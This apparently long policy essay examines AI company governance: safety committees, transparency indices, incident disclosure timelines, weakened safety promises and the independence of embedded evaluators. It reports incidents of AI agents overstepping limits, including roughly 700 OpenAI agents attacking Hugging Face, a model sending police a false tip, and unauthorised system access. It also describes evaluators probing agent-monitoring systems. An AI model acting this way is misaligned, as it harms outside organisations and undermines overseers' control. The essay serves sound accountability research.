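Management appears to have made that decision. Ray reported that Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, explained it to the press. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* attributed the choice to OpenAI, and Jackson called it "seemingly unilateral". These accounts do not credit the safety committee or a regulator with stopping the model. OpenAI's rules leave release decisions to the chief executive or someone he designates.

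The decision still counts against the view that OpenAI always puts revenue first. It came just before the company's annual developer conference, and Jackson noted that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. The loss was limited, though, because OpenAI planned to build later versions on the same base model. But managers made this decision themselves, so it doesn't show that the board would restrain them. If the next chief executive wanted to release a similar model, only the committee could stop the release.

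The committee may have influenced the decision in a way that nobody has described. Its members could have objected in private, or Jain's team could have acted because it expected them to. If the committee saw the test results and asked for a delay before management decided, its influence would be a plausible cause. If it learned of the decision afterwards, it had no influence on this release. California's attorney general could ask for the dates, since the memorandum gives his office quarterly meetings with senior company staff.

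The committee's control over the rules for such decisions is also unclear. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company complies with AI laws in California and the European Union, states that managers present material changes to the committee "for oversight", but it does not require the committee to approve them. The memorandum's approval right is broad enough to suggest that the committee could refuse a change, but without an example, outsiders cannot tell whether management would accept the refusal.

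Christiano's arrival makes a refusal more likely. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of advanced AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He counts as a co-opted director under the co-option measure because he joined under Altman, but his statement suggests he is independent of management. He also wrote that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, but outsiders cannot yet verify the safety committee's deliberations.

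### Drift towards profit and overreach by guardians

Critics of these boards disagree about how they are likely to fail. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described one danger, which they called amoral drift. Suppose a buyer plans to drop some of a company's costly safeguards and therefore offers a high price for it. A small shareholder may dislike the plan, but her few shares won't decide the outcome, so she takes the money. Knowing this, the directors drop the safeguards themselves before a buyer appears, so that they can keep their jobs.

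A founder can try to prevent this by moving power from shareholders to protected directors, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that the greater threat comes from scarce engineers and computing suppliers, which it calls "superstakeholders". AI companies pay them partly in equity, so they want profits just as shareholders do. An ordinary shareholder who objects to a decision can sell, but engineers can leave together and a supplier can withhold the computing power the company needs. On this account, OpenAI's directors lost in 2023 because they were protected from investors but not from the company's staff or Microsoft.

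The chapter considers linking employees' equity to safety results, or borrowing money on terms that dilute existing owners if the company abandons its mission. It concedes that safety is hard to measure, that some harms might appear long after employees have collected their shares, and that few investors would lend on such terms.

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School worry about the opposite failure. Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026) summarizes their paper, whose main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission and largely choose its own members. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in Israeli-controlled territories. Lawsuits followed, and several US state pension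 funds sold their Unilever shares. Fried and Reiter argue that the fallout contributed to billions of dollars in lost market value. The board also failed to achieve its aim, because Unilever then transferred the rights needed to keep the ice cream on sale there.

Fried and Reiter call this "Ben & Jerry's risk", meaning that directors who answer to nobody may overreach and harm both the investors and the mission. They see the same pattern at OpenAI, where Altman's dismissal endangered the company's finances and led to the departure of most of the board and, later, several prominent safety researchers. They think Anthropic's investors are better protected because those investors understood that a large enough majority could remove the mission's guardians. However, loops could not find that power in the charter in force in October 2026.

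Both accounts explain why the 2023 board lost, but neither fully fits the case. If the dismissal was about trust and not safety, the directors did not put safety before profit, and employees did not defeat a decision to do so. Ben & Jerry's is also an imperfect comparison because its directors took a position on a political conflict, while an AI company's directors would usually be judging whether its own product could hurt people, which is closer to what any board should do.

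The disagreement matters because the remedies conflict. Letting investors remove directors would limit overreach but make drift easier. Stronger protection for directors would do the reverse. The four signs don't help detect overreach, because they all indicate directors who are too close to management. OpenAI's board in 2023 had low co-option and was willing to dismiss its chief executive, but it had not prepared staff, investors or the public for the decision.

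Requiring directors to explain a refusal would reduce both risks. If the safety committee halted a model and published the test results behind its decision, employees would find it harder to dismiss the halt as a power struggle. Investors who disagreed could challenge the evidence instead of trying to replace the committee's members.

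## Hidden decisions and commitments changed without explanation

The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee does not publish its deliberations, so outsiders cannot tell whether its members argue over every release or never ask a question. Some of this privacy is reasonable, because directors speak more freely when nobody will quote them, and the test results they review may show how to misuse a model. To judge a company's silence, outsiders have to work out which information it has good reason to withhold.

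### Opacity and justified secrecy

Opacity means withholding what an overseer needs to judge a decision, so it depends on both the overseer and the decision. The floor plan of a data centre is secret, but nobody needs it to judge whether a model was safe to release. If executives keep the result of a failed safety test from the directors, however, the decision to release the model is opaque to the board, even if the company publishes the result a year later.

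Companies have good reasons for some secrecy. A description of an unrepaired security flaw helps attackers, a training method that took years to develop is valuable to competitors, and users' conversations contain personal data. These are reasons to keep a fact from the public. They are much weaker reasons to keep it from a bound outsider, meaning someone whom the law or a contract forbids to pass it on, such as a government scientist with a security clearance. Two questions therefore help to separate opacity from justified secrecy:

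1. Could the company show the fact to a bound outsider? If it could but refuses, confidentiality is probably not the real reason.
2. Does the company disclose that the decision exists? Nobody can ask for the reasons behind a decision they have never heard of.

Suppose a company discovers that its new model gives useful help with making a pathogen, adds a filter and releases the model. It should not publish the dangerous answers, but it can show them to a government laboratory and announce that it released a model with a dangerous capability because it judged the filter good enough. If it does neither, the danger of the answers is a poor excuse, since it could have announced the decision without revealing them.

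The test also applies to legal documents. The existence of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is public knowledge, but the trust agreement was still unpublished in October 2026. A document about who can appoint and remove trustees is unlikely to help an attacker or a competitor, so the usual reasons for secrecy don't seem to justify withholding all of it.

The second question needs an exception for emergencies. A company that has just noticed an intruder in its systems may have to hide even that for a few days to keep the intruder from covering their tracks. The first question's bigger weakness is that a bound outsider may see everything and do nothing. The public cannot tell a regulator who ignored a problem from one who found none. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which covers 13 developers, warned that voluntary commitments and recent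 laws increasingly send information behind closed doors. It argued that private disclosure cannot create public trust by itself.

### What a good answer contains

A company can also reply to every question and still reveal very little. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, asked what an AI company would have to publish to show that somebody there can stop a dangerous system. They expected most companies to respond with fluent statements that nobody could check, so they required four things of a good answer:

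- a decision owner, meaning a named person with the authority to decide, rather than a committee or a job title;
- the date on which the arrangement took effect, or will take effect;
- a number that someone else could measure, such as how many decisions staff challenged;
- a stop that someone has used, or has tested under independent observation, or else an honest statement that neither has happened.

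If any of the four is missing, Rosenbacke and colleagues would publish the reply as a non-answer. They do not want the number of stops treated as a score, because frequent stops could come from vigilant supervision or careless earlier work. They consider it more informative to count the decisions that changed after a challenge, before anybody had to stop anything.

Their main proposal for producing such answers is a decision record, which the company writes before it acts. The record covers who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision, and what happened afterwards. The full version would go to an outside supervisor. The public would see a summary with the decision owner's name, whether anyone had objected, and the outcome. Only the supervisor would see the objectors' names, so that a junior employee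 could object without being punished for it. The company could withhold other details if it stated why and for how long, but it could never hide that the record existed.

An executive who overrode a warning would be named. This could make people too cautious, and Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing very sick patients. They therefore want reviewers to judge how someone reached a decision rather than how it turned out. An executive who answered the warning in writing but turned out to be wrong would have a defence, while one who ignored it would not.

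The record would have to cover much more than releases. A release may follow hundreds of earlier decisions, and some of them, such as which tests to run or which incidents to class as minor, may have made it almost inevitable. Recording them all would take time, and staff would have an incentive to class most decisions as too small to record. A list of who holds which power would also show hackers, and anyone else who wanted to influence a release, whom to target.

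There is no evidence yet that the record would work at an AI company. Rosenbacke and colleagues disclose that three of the four of them work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have an interest in its adoption. The rule against job titles seems too strict for a chief executive, whom anyone can identify from the title. The rule is more useful for a company like OpenAI, whose policy lets the chief executive delegate a release decision to an unnamed person.

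Google's published release procedure sounds reasonable but leaves out a lot. According to the company's description, quoted in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), Google may start by testing a model internally, then give it to trusted outside testers, then open it to a small portion of its users. It may also introduce the model in some countries and languages before others. It requires extra testing and protections before releasing a product to people under 18.

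| Requirement | What Google's description contains |
|---|---|
| Decision owner | Only "we" |
| Date | None |
| Number | None, apart from the age limit of 18; the "small portion" of users could be any size |
| Stop | No person who can halt a release, and no example or test of a halt |

Google's description therefore fails on all four points. It also uses the words "as appropriate" and "may", so Google could skip every stage except the extra steps for under-18s and still claim to have followed its procedure. Google was answering a narrower question, though, about the stages of a release. Someone at Google may be able to stop a model, but a reader couldn't find out who from this text.

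### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Wan and colleagues gave Google credit for that same description because their index measures something different. It has 100 yes-or-no indicators of whether a company has made particular information public. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and labour; 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and release; and 36 cover how people use it and what the company does about misuse.

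The 2025 edition, the third and newest, scored 13 companies on their flagship models as of May 2025. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents with the help of an AI agent. Two people scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then contest their scores, and the average had risen by almost 10 points by the end of that process.

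| Company | 2024 score | 2025 score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| xAI | Not scored | 14 |

IBM came first with 95, and xAI tied with the image company Midjourney for last place. The average for all 13 companies was 41, down from 58 in 2024 and slightly above the first edition's 37 in 2023.

This 17-point fall exaggerates how much companies changed. The researchers kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged and made several others stricter. A company could once earn a point with almost any description of what its model can do, but now it must list the abilities it specifically trained for. The set of companies changed too. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores the four newcomers at 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without them, the 2025 average is about 49. The same nine companies averaged about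 55 in 2024, and at least some of their fall of about 6 points must come from the stricter indicators.

Two other findings are better evidence that companies have become more secretive. Some companies stopped disclosing information they had previously published. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies also became less willing to take part. The share of contacted companies that submitted a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Anthropic was among those that stopped submitting one, although it still scored higher than the other frontier companies.

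Companies reveal least about their training data, the computing power they use, and what happens after release. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for disclosing what goes into a model. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, and a model trained on the test questions can look more capable than it is. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' capabilities, but only four tested for risks before release and reported the results at release. Anthropic and OpenAI were the only frontier companies among those four.

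Companies therefore publish most where publishing helps them sell. Wan and colleagues point out that reports on capabilities attract customers, while reports on risks can invite lawsuits. They also conclude that opacity is largely a choice, because IBM disclosed nearly everything and xAI almost nothing under similar conditions. But IBM estimated that its model cost $10 million to build, and a company that spends far more on a frontier model has more valuable secrets to protect. A better comparison is between frontier companies, where Anthropic scored more than three times as high as xAI.

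Security explains less of this secrecy than companies suggest. Anthropic and Google both cited it as a reason for withholding some of the information, yet both earned the point for disclosing how they prevent the theft of their models. If a company can describe those defences without weakening them, it can probably also publish an organisation chart of the teams that build and release its models. Only AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer (which sells AI to businesses) had done so. Such a chart would help an outsider find the decision owner that Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for. However, a company could earn all 100 points without explaining any of its decisions.

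### How long bad news takes to come out

Investigators cannot date a decision that a company never reveals, but they can build a timeline of an incident. They should find out when it happened, when staff first saw a sign of it, when the company understood it, when the company told the people affected, and when it told the public. A long gap before the company understood the incident suggests poor monitoring, and only a gap after that suggests the company was reluctant to disclose it.

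| Stage | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic and the police tip |
|---|---|---|
| The event | Began 7 May; break-in on 9 July | 18 July |
| The company understood it | 20 July | 28 September |
| The affected organisation knew | By 16 July, from its own monitoring | 7 October, from Anthropic |
| The company told the public | 21 July | 9 October |

*All dates are in 2026.*

In May, OpenAI engineers saw AI agents making some unauthorised use of the internet during tests, but they did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July, according to a UN scientific panel that Rosenbacke and colleagues cite. Fortune (2026) reported that the breach originated in a test on 7 May. OpenAI therefore took about 50 to 74 days to understand what its engineers had seen, depending on when in May they saw it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the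 company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face announced on 16 July that AI agents had attacked it, and OpenAI contacted the company about the attack without realising that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI did not make the connection until 20 July, but it admitted responsibility the next day.

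The details took longer to come out. Fortune (2026) reported that in late July, Hugging Face published a 23-page account, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier statement and promised more. OpenAI staff revealed the May date at a security conference on 5 August, and the company published its full report on 26 August. An outside review that day found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face, although earlier accounts had suggested one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that some facts were still missing.

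A company may change its account for honest reasons. Hugging Face also revised its account several times, and Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* argues that it did so because the evidence changed. A company that waited until it was certain would have told its customers nothing for weeks. To tell an honest revision from a delayed admission, an investigator would compare when the company learned each fact with when it published it. If OpenAI learned only in August that the incident had begun on 7 May, it did not withhold the date, but if it knew in July, it should explain why its first statements left the date out. The outside review could not settle every such point because, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* pointed out, it covered a specific set of questions and not the root cause.

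On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reported that Anthropic discovered this on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police system had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached homicide investigators, but the department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip unacceptable.

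The full delay was 81 days. Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72, so most of the problem was weak monitoring. The other nine days are harder to excuse, because a phone call would have been enough to tell the police that the tip was false, even if Anthropic was looking for similar cases. Legal deadlines for reporting incidents, where they exist, usually run from discovery, so they would not cover the first 72 days.

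Counting disclosed incidents would give the wrong impression of both OpenAI and Anthropic. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three cases, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. A company that never searched would have had nothing to report, so it is worth asking how many records each company searched, and why it started, before comparing their incidents.

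### Comparing dated versions of a promise

A company can weaken a public promise by publishing a new version without saying what it removed. Readers now have more safety frameworks to check for such changes. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the number of companies with these frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12.

The comparison should start with dated copies, and it is safer to use ones saved by someone other than the company, such as those in the Internet Archive. A company's own list of changes is useful, but the company may describe a deletion as a clarification. The reader then compares the copies clause by clause, looking for missing promises, "will" changed to "may", changed thresholds, new exceptions, and decisions reassigned to someone more junior. For every important change, the reader asks whether it made the promise stronger or weaker, who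 approved it, whether the company gave a reason, and what commercial events happened around the same time.

Google made the clearest deletion. Its 2018 AI principles listed applications that it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. On 4 February 2025 it published new principles without that list. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and the senior executive James Manyika explained the change by saying that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. The new text still mentions international law and human rights, but it is weaker because violations are harder to prove. Showing that Google failed to weigh benefits against risks is much harder than showing that it built a weapon, which the old list ruled out.

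From 2019, OpenAI capped what investors could earn, with any excess going to the nonprofit. Weiss recounts in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that in late 2024 the company announced plans that would have affected both the caps and the nonprofit's control of the company. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control but dropped the caps, weakening that safeguard. Sam Altman's reason was that caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate advanced AI, but not when there were many strong competitors. OpenAI also described the new public benefit corporation as a way to ensure that its "mission and commercial success advance together" (quoted in Future of Life Institute, 2026).

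OpenAI also changed the wording of its mission in the same period. In its tax return for 2023, it described AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its return for 2024, it mentioned only ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. OpenAI had used the shorter version in its charter since 2018, so the missing words are weak evidence. The removal of the caps is much better evidence, because it changed who gets the money.

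Since 2023, Anthropic's safety framework had included a promise to pause training more powerful models if the company lacked adequate safeguards for them. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, largely replaced that promise with a narrower one that depends on Anthropic being ahead of its competitors. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. The new version also strengthened Anthropic's commitment to report publicly on risk by requiring regular reports, a change that a reader who compared only the sections on pausing would miss.

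| Change | Who approved it | Nearby commercial event |
|---|---|---|
| Google drops its list of forbidden uses | Not stated; two executives announced it | Quarterly results the same day; a Pentagon AI contract five months later |
| OpenAI drops its profit caps | OpenAI's board, after talks with two attorneys general | A funding round of up to $40 billion, part of which depended on restructuring |
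| Anthropic narrows its promise to pause | The board, which had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust | A $30 billion funding round about two weeks earlier |

All three companies explained their changes by citing competition. This reason is hard to assess. One company's restraint may well achieve little while others go ahead, but that was just as true when these companies made their promises. Google knew in 2018 that other companies would build weapons. A better explanation would include what the company had learned since then.

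The timing of commercial events is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a company has a funding round, major contract or flagship release every 90 days, and a reader counts any date within 30 days of one as near it. About two-thirds of all dates would be near an event, so most changes would look suspicious even if they were unrelated to money. A contract that makes payment depend on the change is much stronger evidence. Of these three cases, only OpenAI's has one. Its investor SoftBank could have cut its contribution by $10 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025.

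### Whether company structures gave way to money

Lévesque's study for the AI Now Institute, which campaigns against the concentration of power in technology companies, generalizes from cases like these. Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic have different legal structures, but Lévesque found that all three converge on profit when their missions conflict with making money, which suggests that the structures make little difference. In *Coming Soon*, an announcement of the study, Lévesque (2026) went further, writing that the structures "cannot withstand financial pressure" and that going public makes that pressure worse.

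AI companies face real financial pressure. Lévesque cites Anthropic's operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* suggested that OpenAI might already have drifted substantially from its original commitments by the time Altman returned in 2023. Hart and Zingales's theory of amoral drift predicts a similar result.

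Three companies are very few for a general claim about structures, though. In a post for the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI), the legal scholar Gad Weiss declined to generalise from OpenAI and Anthropic because two companies would be too small a sample even if all the necessary information were public. Adding Alphabet helps a little because it has no special structure and can serve as a comparison. But Alphabet also differs from the other two in having an enormous advertising business to pay for its AI.

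Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all weakened a promise, which fits Lévesque's claim, but anyone who looks for weakened promises at three large companies will find some. A fairer test would list every change each company made to its promises over several years, including those that strengthened them, such as Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to give its trust regular briefings. If companies mostly weakened promises when they needed money and strengthened them at other times, financial pressure would be a likely cause. It would be hard to blame financial pressure if both kinds of change were equally common before funding rounds.

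OpenAI's restructuring also counts against the strongest form of the claim. The nonprofit kept control of the company despite investors' interest in a more conventional arrangement. This part of OpenAI's structure survived because the attorneys general insisted on it, which they had the legal right to do only because OpenAI had begun as a charity. They would have had no such power over Alphabet.

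This fits a more moderate version of Lévesque's argument, that structure alone does not make a company follow its mission. Her study therefore examines how outsiders can enforce a mission, including through the securities laws that apply once a company sells shares to the public. Since its listing in November, Anthropic has had to describe its governance and risks in regular filings, and investors can sue over false statements in them. These suits would protect investors' money, not the public, but the filings give outsiders a dated text that the company cannot quietly edit.

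## Auditors and evaluators who depend on the company

Investors can sue Anthropic over a false statement in its filings only if someone discovers that it is false. A reader can compare two versions of a safety framework, but can't tell from them whether the company ran its tests properly or reported all the results. An outsider has to see the company's models and records to find that out. The outsider usually needs the company's permission, and sometimes its money, and may hesitate to write a report that would lead the company to withdraw both.

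### Three jobs and six questions

An evaluator tests a model, for example by trying to make it help with a cyberattack. An auditor checks a company's claims against a standard, such as its own safety framework or a law. A supervisor can order the company to change something. If a company claimed that its monitoring software catches nearly all dangerous actions by its AI agents, an evaluator would try to get an agent past the software, and an auditor would check whether the company's records support the claim. A supervisor could forbid the company to run the agents until it had fixed the software. One organisation may do several of these jobs, but an evaluator without a supervisor's powers can't order changes, even after publishing an alarming result.

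Six questions help to show how far any of these checkers depends on the company:

1. *Who chooses the checker?* A company that makes the choice can pick someone lenient and drop anyone who turns out to be strict.
2. *Who pays?* A fee matters most when the checker also needs next year's fee. Free computing time or the prospect of a takeover can have a similar effect.
3. *Who sets the scope?* An honest checker will still miss a problem in a system that the contract leaves out.
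4. *What may the checker see?* Someone who sees only the documents that management selected is unlikely to discover what management held back.
5. *Who controls publication?* A company that can delete findings can make a critical report look favourable. A right to delete trade secrets is easier to defend, provided the checker can tell readers that something is missing.
6. *What follows a disagreement?* The company may have to fix the problem or answer in writing, or it may be free to ignore the report and hire someone else.

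A bad answer to one of the six questions can undermine good answers to the other five. For example, an auditor with full access and a government salary does little for the public if the company can keep the report secret. Dependent auditors aren't necessarily dishonest, and plenty of people write critical reports about those who pay them. Measuring how often dependence distorts a report requires someone to repeat the checker's work, which a team of economists arranged in India.

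### The trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat requires many industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their air and water pollution each year and report to the state's environmental regulator. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for some plants but not others, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

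The trial covered 473 plants over two years. A random draw put about half of them under new rules, while the rest kept the old system. Since only chance separated the two groups, any large difference that appeared between them later probably came from the rules. The new rules had four parts:

- Each plant received an auditor at random instead of choosing one.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, fixed in advance.
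- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of the plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings came close to those of the engineers.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. At least 52% of plants were therefore over the limit despite being reported as compliant. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit, as would be expected if auditors invented numbers to show compliance.

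The new rules made auditors 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or about a fifth of the typical difference between plants, even though the regulator had not changed the limits or the penalties. The heaviest polluters made the largest cuts.

Some audit firms in Gujarat worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new ones, which changed who hired and paid them. This matters for AI, where discussions of independence often turn into discussions of whether particular evaluators are good people. But the trial tested the new rules as a package, so it can't show how much central payment would have achieved without the repeat measurements.

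The finding about honesty probably applies to AI too, because a checker whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to please it in any industry. But the repeat measurements would be harder to copy. A second engineer can measure emissions from the same chimney a few days later and compare the reading with a legal limit. There is no agreed test for whether a model would deceive its developer, and two competent evaluators may disagree in good faith. There are also only a handful of frontier AI companies and few qualified evaluators, which would leave few options for assigning evaluators at random.

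The effect on pollution is less likely to carry over to AI companies. Plants had a reason to respond to honest reports because the regulator reading them could close a plant or have its water and electricity cut off. Most readers of a report on an AI company have no such power, so the same reform might produce more honest reports without changing what the companies do.

### Arthur Andersen and the Boeing 737 MAX

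Enron, an American energy company, paid its auditor Arthur Andersen $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. When Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to how Enron accounted for some of its deals, Enron complained and Andersen removed him from work on Enron. In late 2001 Enron reduced its previously reported profits by nearly $600 million and went bankrupt. Andersen collapsed the following year, after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice by destroying documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

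Congress responded by requiring a committee of the board, rather than the executives, to hire the auditor, though companies still pay for their own audits. Congress also banned auditors from doing most consulting for the companies they audit, and created a public body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), to inspect them.

Boeing's case shows that legal authority is not enough either. Its government regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), let Boeing employees do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX on the agency's behalf. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software responding to a faulty sensor repeatedly pushed their noses down. The House transportation committee's final report (2020) describes employees in this role who did not tell the FAA what they knew. It also cites a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents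 had felt undue pressure and 29% feared the consequences of reporting it.

The FAA delegated the work to Boeing partly because Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than FAA staff did, and an AI agency would be tempted to do the same. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has named the FAA as a model for regulating AI, according to The Decoder. He wants qualified third parties to do the testing. That would avoid the problem at Boeing if someone other than the AI company chose the testers.

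### What the embedded evaluators have been able to do

Outside evaluators have usually tested a finished or nearly finished model shortly before release. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that these tests could not have caught the breach of Hugging Face, because it began much earlier in development. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, usually in its offices, with employee-like access to systems, staff and documents.

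*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes two early attempts. In March 2026, one employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach. They could not question the model involved, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

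In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised the same access.

Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work under these terms. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received desks and company equipment, and Anthropic kept the right to require redactions. Anthropic says that its evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. It has also appointed Accenture, a consulting firm that formed a partnership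 with Anthropic in 2025 to sell services based on its models. Andersen made the mistake of selling both scrutiny and other services. Accenture may do careful work, but it has more to lose from a quarrel with Anthropic than METR does.

METR's first long assessment concerned how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks, starting before Amodei's pledge, and held about 15 interviews. They took no payment, but Anthropic let them use its models for free. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

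Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers catch up. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, so the redactions did not suppress an unwelcome finding. But readers who can't see the evidence have to rely on METR's judgement, which makes METR's independence more important.

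Gyges argues that METR is not independent enough. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that under the rules for accountants, someone who had dated or lived with the people they were auditing would have a conflict of interest. Anthropic can also revoke any authority METR has over it.

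METR's later conduct counts partly against this criticism. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in July had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. The public version of Anthropic's report said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which put the central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the company had exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

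No reader of the public version could have found that out, so the access was useful. It is weaker evidence of METR's independence, because METR still agreed with Anthropic on the main question. Publishing a finding that could delay a major release would be a harder test. Anthropic's response to such disagreements would also be informative. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and expected the company to revise the public text accordingly. Outsiders can compare the dated texts to see whether a review changed anything.

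OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They get access to "some of the same internal resources" that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of all four choices but argues that they are getting less than the employee-level access Altman promised. METR, for example, will set its own priorities, but only within the company's largest reinforcement learning run, so it could do excellent work and still miss a problem in another run.

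Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that six people will spend four months at OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' control. They may explain publicly how any limits affected their work. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential evidence, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell the team unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, although Apollo can reveal that OpenAI declined to confirm something. This rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but an employee's remark may be the only early sign of an undocumented problem.

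Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and the main audience for its findings will be OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal shows some independence, but an evaluator that might later sell itself to the company it examines has an unusually strong reason to stay friendly.

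### Standards for outside audits

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) a few days after the September pledges. The letter calls for evaluators to have editorial control, pay that doesn't depend on their findings, the same access as the company's senior risk staff, and protection from retaliation. It also calls for them to have no other significant business with the company and to be able to talk directly to its board, and for a limit on how long the company has to request redactions. The letter allows redactions that protect intellectual property, so a company could meet its conditions and still keep most of the important evidence from the public, as Anthropic did.

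Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. A company that refused to show something would have to tell the evaluator why. Serious disagreements would go to a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and later to a government agency if nobody else dealt with them. Referring disagreements to these bodies would help with the sixth question, because executives would no longer be the only people who had to respond.

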